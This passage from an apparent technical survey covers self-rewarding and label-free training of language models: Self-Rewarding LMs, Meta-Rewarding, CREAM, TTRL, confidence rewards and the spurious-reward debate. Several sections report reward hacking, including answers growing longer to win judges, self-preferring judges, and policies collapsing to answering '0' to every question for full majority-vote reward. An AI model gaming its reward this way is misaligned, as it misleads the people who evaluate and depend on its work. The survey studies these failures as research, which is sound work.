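| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on likely errors | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| People only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Xu and colleagues think their method beat full human labeling because it left out noisy pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons and might share some of GPT-4o's preferences, but the policies trained only on GPT-4o's labels did worst.

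Researchers can also use human labels to measure the AI labeler's error. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally remove bias. Their method takes the pairs that have both labels, computes the DPO loss with each label, and subtracts the average difference from the loss on the AI-labeled data. It also reweights the pairs if the two datasets contain different kinds of responses. In a test on writing positive film reviews, the corrected policy beat the baseline 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for simply mixing the labels and 96.1% for training with all the correct labels.

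That experiment simulated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the "correct" labels, which came from GPT-4o-mini. Random flips add noise rather than bias, so the result is weak evidence about a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

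## Self-Rewarding Language Models: the trained model as its own judge

In Google's strict version of direct RLAIF, the judge was the policy's starting checkpoint and stayed fixed while the policy trained. In January 2024, Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University let the judge change too. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, they trained a model in rounds, and each new model replaced the previous one as both writer and judge. They wanted to avoid relying on human preference data, which may hold a model to human level, and on a frozen reward model, which cannot improve during training. Judging an answer is a form of instruction following, so a model that got better at following instructions might also become a better judge.

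### Teaching the model to answer and to judge

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. One set had 3,200 prompts with top-ranked human answers, and the other had 1,630 examples of judging answers.

Open Assistant contains rankings but no written judgments, so the researchers generated judgments with a model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers. For each response, the model wrote a short justification and a score. Just as STaR keeps only rationales that lead to the correct answer, the researchers kept only judgments whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. They also threw out some of the many judgments that gave a score of 4.

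Under the scoring prompt, the model awards each response up to five points. A response earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering its basic elements. The fourth is for a clear, well-organized answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The model justifies its score in up to 100 words before giving the total.

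### One round, with numbers

After this seed training, each round has five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, reads eight sample prompts and writes new ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each new prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, because its scores vary from one sample to the next, and the researchers average them.
4. The answer with the highest average becomes the winner and the one with the lowest the loser. If the two averages are equal, the researchers drop the pair.
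5. DPO trains the model on these pairs. The resulting model writes and judges the answers in the next round.

Suppose a prompt asks why the sea is salty, and the model gives its four answers these invented scores:

| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| D | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |

C becomes the winner and D the loser, and training ignores A and B. The DPO loss starts at 0.69. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so if training raises the log-probability of C by 3 and lowers that of D by 5, the gap is $0.1 \times (3+5) = 0.8$ and the loss falls to 0.37. The loss uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair scored 4.67 and 4.33 would count just as much, even though their totals across the three scorings differ by only one point.

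All the scoring in a round happens before training begins, so the judge changes only between rounds. No step in the loop uses human rankings to correct the new judge.

The losing answers turned out to be necessary. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on 11,254 answers that had earned a perfect score, the model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Mahan and colleagues later found, similarly, that their LLM judge improved only when training included incorrect judgments.

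### Better answers, or longer ones

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The self-rewarding model's win rate was 9.94% after seed training, 15.38% after one round of self-reward and 20.44% after two. The last figure was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.19%) and one version of GPT-4 (15.76%). In direct comparisons on 256 other prompts, the final model beat its predecessor on 47.7%, lost on 12.5% and tied on the rest. Members of the research team also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer, and also preferred the later models.

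The answers also became much longer, with their average length on AlpacaEval rising from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Both GPT-4 and people tend to favor long answers, so the win rates overstate the improvement by an unknown amount. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave open whether their method leads to reward hacking. They also ran no safety evaluation.

The model improved little at mathematics. On MT-Bench, its combined score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers think the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better, and note that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning. The scoring prompt is another likely cause, since it awards points for relevance, clarity and expertise but includes no instruction to check calculations.

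### How much the judge improved

To test the judge, Yuan and colleagues had it score human-written answers that volunteers had ranked, and counted how often it ordered a pair the same way the volunteers had. A model trained only on the 3,200 answers agreed with the volunteers on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-reward raised it to 80.4% and then 81.7%.

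The judge therefore improved without new judging data, but 13.6 of the 16.6 points came from examples that human rankings had filtered. The remaining three points are a small gain on a test with only about 190 prompts. The test also used answers written by people, while in the training loop the judge ranks the model's own answers.

The judging examples were also important to the loop. Without them, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and most of the scores it did give were 4. With so many ties, the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. The resulting models still improved on the baseline, but by much less.

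### What stayed outside

An external anchor can enter training in six places, and Self-Rewarding Language Models removes it from one, the judge's weights. The method has no answer check, but neither did InstructGPT.

| Place | External anchor |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama 2-Chat wrote them, using human prompts as examples |
| Standard | The researchers' scoring prompt |
| Labels | 3,200 human answers and 1,630 judging examples filtered by human rankings |
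| Answer check | None |
| Judge's weights | None, since the judge is the policy |
| When to stop | Claude 2 compared checkpoints, and the researchers set the number of rounds |

The wording of the grading prompt made a large difference. The researchers also tried an older prompt that asked the model to choose among five described grades of quality instead of adding up points. With that prompt, the baseline's accuracy dropped from 65.1% to 26.6%, and its scores had a slight negative correlation with the human rankings. People needed those rankings to detect the problem.

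Two other models, each with its own prior training, also influenced the process. Meta's Llama 2-Chat had gone through RLHF on human preferences. Anthropic's Claude 2 compared answers to 253 prompts after every 200 training steps to determine when a round should end, so the method did not depend on the self-reward to show when that reward had stopped being useful.

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, appeared the same month and uses human answers instead of a judge. In every round, the human answer to a prompt is the winner and the current model's answer is the loser. Yuan and colleagues point out that this requires a human answer for each prompt, and that the model stops improving once its answers are as good as the human ones.

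In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared self-rewarding training with SPIN on Llama-3.1-8B. Self-rewarding training raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 6.0% to 19.7%, while the better of two versions of SPIN reached only 7.2%. They attribute SPIN's weaker result to its fixed set of preferred answers, which can't improve as the model does. Those answers were written by humans and came from the same collection as the seed data, so the model may also have had little left to learn from them.

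### Do models favor their own writing?

A model that grades itself might prefer its own text even when it is no better. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model each compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. If GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time purely because they were better, GPT-3.5 should have preferred its own only 30% of the time. For each pair of models, the two shares added up to more than 100%, so at least one model in the pair was favoring itself.

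GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text, self-preference rose along with recognition. They suspect recognition causes the preference, but acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it.

Later work found less self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) warns that win rates alone can't separate bias from real differences in quality. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model probably also judges poorly on questions it answers wrongly. They took cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced it with another model's equally poor answer, and checked how often the judge still voted for the replacement. Such mistaken votes accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference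 in four earlier experiments, and about half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

Some bias remained, and in one model family it increased with model size. On AlpacaEval questions, Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no extra preference for their own inferior answers. The extra preference was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Labels can also bias judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges showed no significant self-preference when the material carried little trace of its author, but telling them which items were their own still affected their scores.

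In self-rewarding training, a fixed bonus for the model's own text would not change which of the four answers to a prompt wins, because the same model wrote all of them. A preference for a feature that differs between the answers, such as length, can still change the winner. Self-preference can also affect the result when the judge compares its own answers with another model's, or with those of an earlier version of itself.

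### Meta-Rewarding: judging the judgments

Yuan and colleagues' loop trains the model on answers and relies on its judging to improve as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from a team that included researchers at Meta, trains the judging directly. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one 11 times. It takes the answer whose scores varied most, compares its judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and decides which judgment in each pair is more accurate. The researchers convert these decisions into Elo ratings and use the highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments as the winner and loser in a DPO pair. The model trains on judgments and answers together.

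To limit length, the method also treats answers with scores close to the top as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. Among those close to the bottom, it picks the longest as the loser. In the example about the sea, suppose "close" means within 30% of the range between the highest and lowest averages. A and C are then candidates for winner, and B and D for loser. If C is longer than A, A wins although C scored higher.

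Four rounds of training raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had instruction training, from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2. Length control adjusts for GPT-4's preference for long answers. Most of the gain could be had without judging the judgments. Fine-tuning on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples raised the win rate to 25.5%, and ordinary self-rewarding with the same length limit raised it to 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult questions, the model scored 29.1% with judging the judgments and 27.3% with ordinary self-rewarding, a difference within the margin of error.

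The new layer of judging soon developed a bias toward high scores. The model preferred the judgment with the higher score 63.0% of the time in the first round and 97.7% in the second. Training on those preferences raised the average score for an answer from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the model on judgments in the first two rounds but not in the last two. After all four rounds, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 59.5% of pairs of ordinary answers, excluding ties, compared with 53.1% for ordinary self-rewarding and 56.5% for the original model.

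### CREAM and consistent internal rewards: doubting some of the labels

A judge that has to rank answers will often name a winner when two are equally good, and DPO then trains the model to tell them apart. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use disagreement between successive versions of the model as a sign of such unreliable labels. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank five answers to a prompt. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the two models put eight of them in the same order, their consistency is 0.8. The researchers average this over all prompts to get one number, $C$, and use it to soften the labels:

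$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The second term is the DPO loss with winner and loser swapped. Adding it is equivalent to giving each winner a soft label of $C$, as in Constitutional AI, so the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two rewards (1.39 when $C = 0.8$). Every pair in a round has the same $C$, so the method softens the labels for clear wins as much as for near ties.

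Models with around 7 billion parameters are poor at following a scoring prompt, so CREAM takes its rewards from the probabilities instead. The reward is the log-ratio from the DPO loss, $\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the original. (The mathematical account in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) likewise defines the self-reward as a log-probability, not a prompted score.)

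The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five tests of science, common sense and mathematics. The external judge was a separate reward model that also had the correct answers from the training data.

| Method, after two rounds | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 49.4 | 80.2 |
| Self-rewarding, same rewards | 40.1 | 80.7 |
| CREAM | 50.5 | 83.4 |
| External judge | 59.4 | 82.1 |

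CREAM prevented a collapse in the weaker model but improved it by only about a point, while the external judge improved it by ten. Checking whether two versions of a model agree can reveal random errors in their rankings, but not mistakes that both versions make.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compare two ways a single model can judge responses: through its reply to a judging prompt, and through the reward implied by its probabilities, as in CREAM. During ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. After three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.7%, the same as at the start.

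Their method trains the two judges toward agreement and runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. This raised the win rate from 10.8% to 24.9%, compared with 15.9% for training with an external reward model. The method also penalizes length and averages over several judging prompts. Leaving out any one component in the last round lowered the win rate by at most 2.5 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on any single one.

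### Process-based rewards: judging one step at a time

A model can't tell from a single score which step of a long mathematical solution was wrong, and the score may also be inaccurate. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o as a judge of mathematics. Its agreement with people was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step.

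The model therefore writes six candidates for each step and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the better one. After three rounds, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model improved from 55.9% to 60.6% on average over six tests, while ordinary self-rewarding lowered the average from 57.1% to 55.8%. But about four-fifths of the 4.7-point gain came from eight more correct answers on the two smallest tests, which have 30 and 40 questions.

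This repair again relied on a good deal of outside help. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of human verdicts on individual steps, and used it to choose pairs of steps. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote judgments of those pairs, and the researchers kept the ones that matched the reward model. Fine-tuning on about 4,200 of these judgments gave the 72-billion-parameter model a judging accuracy of 95.6%. Three rounds of self-reward improved the model's mathematics but left its judging accuracy at 95.6%.

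### Temporal Self-Rewarding: keeping winners and losers apart

As a model improves, its worst answers improve as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the winners and losers in each round of ordinary self-rewarding, and the difference between them shrank to a ninth of its original size. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

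Here $\hat r$ is the gap between the two implied rewards. If the winner and the loser are nearly the same, the two gradients in the last bracket nearly cancel, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. The five-point scale may also contribute to the narrowing, because good answers crowd together near the top.

Wang, Wang and colleagues improve how both the winner and the loser of each pair are chosen. The original model also answers each prompt, and its worst answer becomes the loser if it scores lower than the current model's worst. They then train a temporary "future" model on these pairs. If the future model's best answer scores higher than the current model's best, it becomes the winner. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

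After two rounds of this method, Llama-3.1-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.9% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, which used a similar amount of computation. Most of the gain came from using older answers as the losing ones, which gave 25.7% after four rounds without the future model. Llama-3.1-70B improved less, from 35.6% to 38.7%. Because the current model judges its own answers against its predecessor's, self-preference could influence which answers lose, though that might do little harm if the older answers are worse.

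### Gains over successive rounds

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off but ran too few rounds to see it. Each of the later papers proposed a fix for self-rewarding training and used training without that fix as a baseline. Together, these baselines show what happens over more rounds and with other models. The figures are percentages, and "start" means after seed training.

| Model and source | Measure | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
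|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Yuan and colleagues) | Win rate | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, length limited (*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*) | Length-controlled win rate | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Wang, Wang and colleagues) | Length-controlled win rate | 8.7 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (Zhou and colleagues) | Length-controlled win rate | 23.5 | 26.7 | 24.8 | 24.0 | – |
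| Qwen2.5-Math-72B (Zhang and colleagues) | Mathematics accuracy | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 | – |

Mistral-7B-Instruct and the mathematics model peaked after one round, while the two Llama 3 models were still improving after four, though more slowly. The quality of the judge may explain part of the difference. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, Mistral-7B-Instruct was right only about 60% of the time when prompted to act as a judge, whereas the Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to judge from examples that GPT-4o had scored. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the mathematics model is the largest in the table and the Llama 3 models are about as small as Mistral.

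Longer answers can also hide a decline, as they did with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0%, but its ordinary win rate kept rising, from 26.1% to 28.4%, as its answers grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters. Yuan and colleagues reported only the ordinary win rate, and their model's answers grew even faster.

Using a separate judge instead of the model itself helped in some cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried Auto-J, a model built for judging. The version with 6 billion parameters gave about the same results as self-judgment, and the version with 13 billion gave clearly better ones. But a larger judge did not always give better results. In the first round of Meta-Rewarding, the policy reached a win rate of 27.9% with its own judgments and 24.6% with those of Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times the policy's size. The researchers suspect that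 the larger judge favored long answers.

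## Majority votes and confidence as reward: training without an answer key

In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues suggested that STaR could use the model's own most common answer in place of a known one. That October, Huang, Gu and colleagues did much the same with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. Given a few worked examples, PaLM generated 32 rationales for each question. The researchers found the most common answer, kept every rationale that reached it and fine-tuned the model on those rationales.

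In one question, a family orders an appetizer for 10 dollars and four main courses for 20 dollars each, then tips 20% of the total. Two of the three rationales shown in the paper give 108 dollars as the answer. The third omits the appetizer, gives 96 dollars, and is excluded from the data.

Training raised PaLM's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%. Single answers from the original model were right 56.5% of the time, and after training they were about as accurate as the original model's majority vote. Much of what PaLM learned, then, was to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

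Some majority answers were wrong, and their rationales went into the training data too. But larger majorities were more often right, and they also contributed more data, because every agreeing rationale was included, whether a question had six or 30. The questions and the handwritten worked examples came from outside the model.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

PaLM voted once, before training. In April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory put the vote inside a reinforcement learning loop. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers:

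1. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and a program extracts the final answers.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. The researchers keep 32 of the responses for training. Each gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The rewards become advantages by the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the policy updates. The updated model casts the votes in the next step.

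Suppose a model answers the restaurant question eight times, and all eight responses go into training.

| Answer in dollars | Responses | Reward for each | Advantage for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 (correct) | 3 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 96 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a matching response gets a normalized reward of $(1-0.375)/0.484 = 1.29$. An answer key would have given the same rewards. If one of the three correct responses had said 96 instead, 96 would have won by three votes to two. Each 96 would then get 1.29 and each 108 −0.77, and training would make the right answer less likely. The other three responses would still get a raw reward of 0, which is correct because their answers are wrong.

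Zuo and colleagues call those three cases "lucky hits" and use them to explain why TTRL works on questions the model usually gets wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the model's majority vote was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those the answer key would have given. The wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of responses.

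The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because when the vote is wrong, training reinforces only wrong responses. Reinforcement is also stronger when agreement is weaker. If a share $c$ of the responses match the label, each matching response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$, which is 2.24 at 16.6% agreement and 0.33 at 90%. During training in *Hi-TTRL* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), groups with less than 25% agreement had the largest advantages and most often reinforced wrong answers. Groups with at least 75% agreement almost never reinforced wrong answers, but their advantages were small.

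The table gives percent accuracy before and after TTRL. AMC is another American mathematics competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
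| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on GPQA are small, perhaps because wrong answers are more likely to match when there are only four options. In mathematics, TTRL went further than PaLM's single round. After training, single responses from the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate on AMC than the original model's majority vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as fast from majority votes as from the true answers to the same test questions.

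Part of the gain probably came mostly from something other than better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 and 22.3% of the hardest. Its responses to the easiest ones averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. A model that fails easy problems about as often as hard ones is probably failing for some reason other than difficulty, such as reaching the token limit before it finishes. After TTRL, the model solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, in 624 tokens on average, and 39.2% of the hardest.

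### Confidence as reward

A vote needs short final answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most code. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence instead. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a response for its self-certainty:

$$u(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\mathcal{V}|}\log\big(|\mathcal{V}|\;\pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

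Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $|\mathcal{V}|$ its size, $|y|$ the length of the response, and $\pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<i})$ the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. At each position, the inner sum measures how far the model's prediction is from a uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split 0.51 and a 99–1 split 1.61. The scores of several responses to one question then become advantages, as in TTRL.

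Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, and because earlier work had used it to pick good answers from many candidates. But the formula doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. A 99.9–0.1 split already scores 2.76, and the score has no upper limit, so a policy can always increase its reward by becoming more confident.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH with three different rewards. LiveCodeBench tests how well a model writes programs, and CRUXEval-O tests how well it predicts a program's output. The figures are percentages.

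| Reward in training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward worked almost as well as training with an answer key in mathematics and better on code, which was not in the training data. Zhao and colleagues credit this to rewarding the whole response instead of only its last line. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but at baseline it produced repetitive text in the chat format used for the test.

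### The random-reward control

Some models can make large gains without either a vote or a confidence score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when the rewards were random, 13.8 when they depended only on formatting, and 24.1 when they favored an incorrect answer. Rewards based on correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, so random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain from an answer key.

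*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule that stops an update from changing a token's probability too far in one step. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, because each response is as likely to be reinforced as discouraged. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can reach the lower one, 72%. Clipping therefore limits decreases in the probability of likely tokens but not increases, so on average the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps it solve problems.

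Others suspect that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat template lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only recovers that loss.

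Neither account explains all the evidence. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports training on data it describes as uncontaminated and concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the policy's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi, who consider the question open, also describe evidence that the clipping bias is too small to provide a training signal and that other model families can gain too.

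The random-reward control means that a higher score on a Qwen model is not evidence that votes or confidence taught it anything. To provide that evidence, a method would have to beat random rewards on the same model and questions. The main comparisons in TTRL and Intuitor are with the untrained model and with training on an answer key. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families, because random rewards often fail on Llama and OLMo. By that reasoning, TTRL's 15-point gain for Llama on MATH-500 is better evidence than its larger gains for Qwen.

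Even that evidence has since weakened. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with strings of random tokens and set the rewards by coin toss. As long as the prompt still asked the model to solve a math problem, one OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out questions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The random strings contained no mathematics to learn, so the training must have brought out an ability the models already had. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

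### Why the policy settles on one answer

Votes do carry information when the model is right more often than not, but the reward keeps pushing whether it is or not. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, describe this with an equation for a single question. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct answer, and treat all wrong answers as one. The model writes an odd number $K$ of responses, of which $C$ are correct, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, $p$ changes at the rate

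$$\dot p = \eta\, p(1-p)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}\!\left(C - \tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

With three responses, this equals $\sqrt{2}\,\eta\, p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. The reward rises during training whether the model starts at 60% and moves toward always being right or starts at 40% and moves toward always being wrong.

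In that case, the policy would still give different answers to different questions. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, explain how it can lose even this variation. The reward depends only on agreement, so a policy that gives the same answer to every question earns the maximum. On hard questions, where attempts to find the solution disagree, a stock answer is also easier to learn than a solution.

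They saw it happen with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At first, training on votes kept pace with training on true answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the starting model's average accuracy on three competition sets. On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 harder problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the level eventually reached by training with the answer key. Accuracy then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The model was writing essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer whatever the question.

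In June 2025, Zhang, Yao and colleagues warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model trained with majority-vote rewards could earn reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) soon reported a case in which a model reasoned correctly and then answered 0. In April 2026, Rahman, Shen and colleagues described the same behavior in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, after training Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model eventually answered 0 to every question and received the full reward of 1 each time. It correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose should be dissolved in 100 grams of water, and it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, but it answered 0 to both questions.

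The reasoning could stay sound because the reward depended only on the final answer. STaR's filter had the opposite weakness, since it accepted bad reasoning when the answer was right. Training also did little to move the policy out of this state, because when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the votes provide no learning signal.

Confidence rewards fail differently. In *Co-rewarding*, a model rewarded for low entropy, another measure of confidence, ended up repeating a small set of tokens until it hit the length limit. Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Majority voting kept working only with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialized in mathematics. It failed on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, although TTRL had raised the same model from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500. This may be because TTRL trained on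 the test questions for a set number of passes, whereas Rahman and colleagues trained on 1,024 other problems and kept going. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise found that methods of this kind succeeded early and later collapsed, and that small training sets prevented the collapse.

### Repairs, with and without an outside check

The simplest fix is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest choosing when to stop by tracking accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers, so this step still needs an answer key.

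Rahman and colleagues used outside answers before reinforcement learning began. They trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that ended in the correct answer. Majority-vote rewards then improved the model. When they used the same prompts but left out the reasoning, the same rewards didn't help.

Several fixes from 2026 try to use the votes better without adding an outside check. *Hi-TTRL* first measures agreement among half of a group's responses. If they agree too little or too much, the model writes the other half from short opening passages that steer it toward more or less agreement. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it averaged 49.7% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for TTRL and 38.9% for Intuitor. With Qwen3-4B-Base, its advantage over TTRL shrank to 1.5 points. *Group-Marginalized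 Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem: a correct response can earn 1 in one group and 0 in another, depending on the other responses. It averages the response's reward over as many as 10,000 possible groups. For confidence rewards, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) compares responses with one another and uses the result selectively, instead of rewarding average self-certainty throughout.

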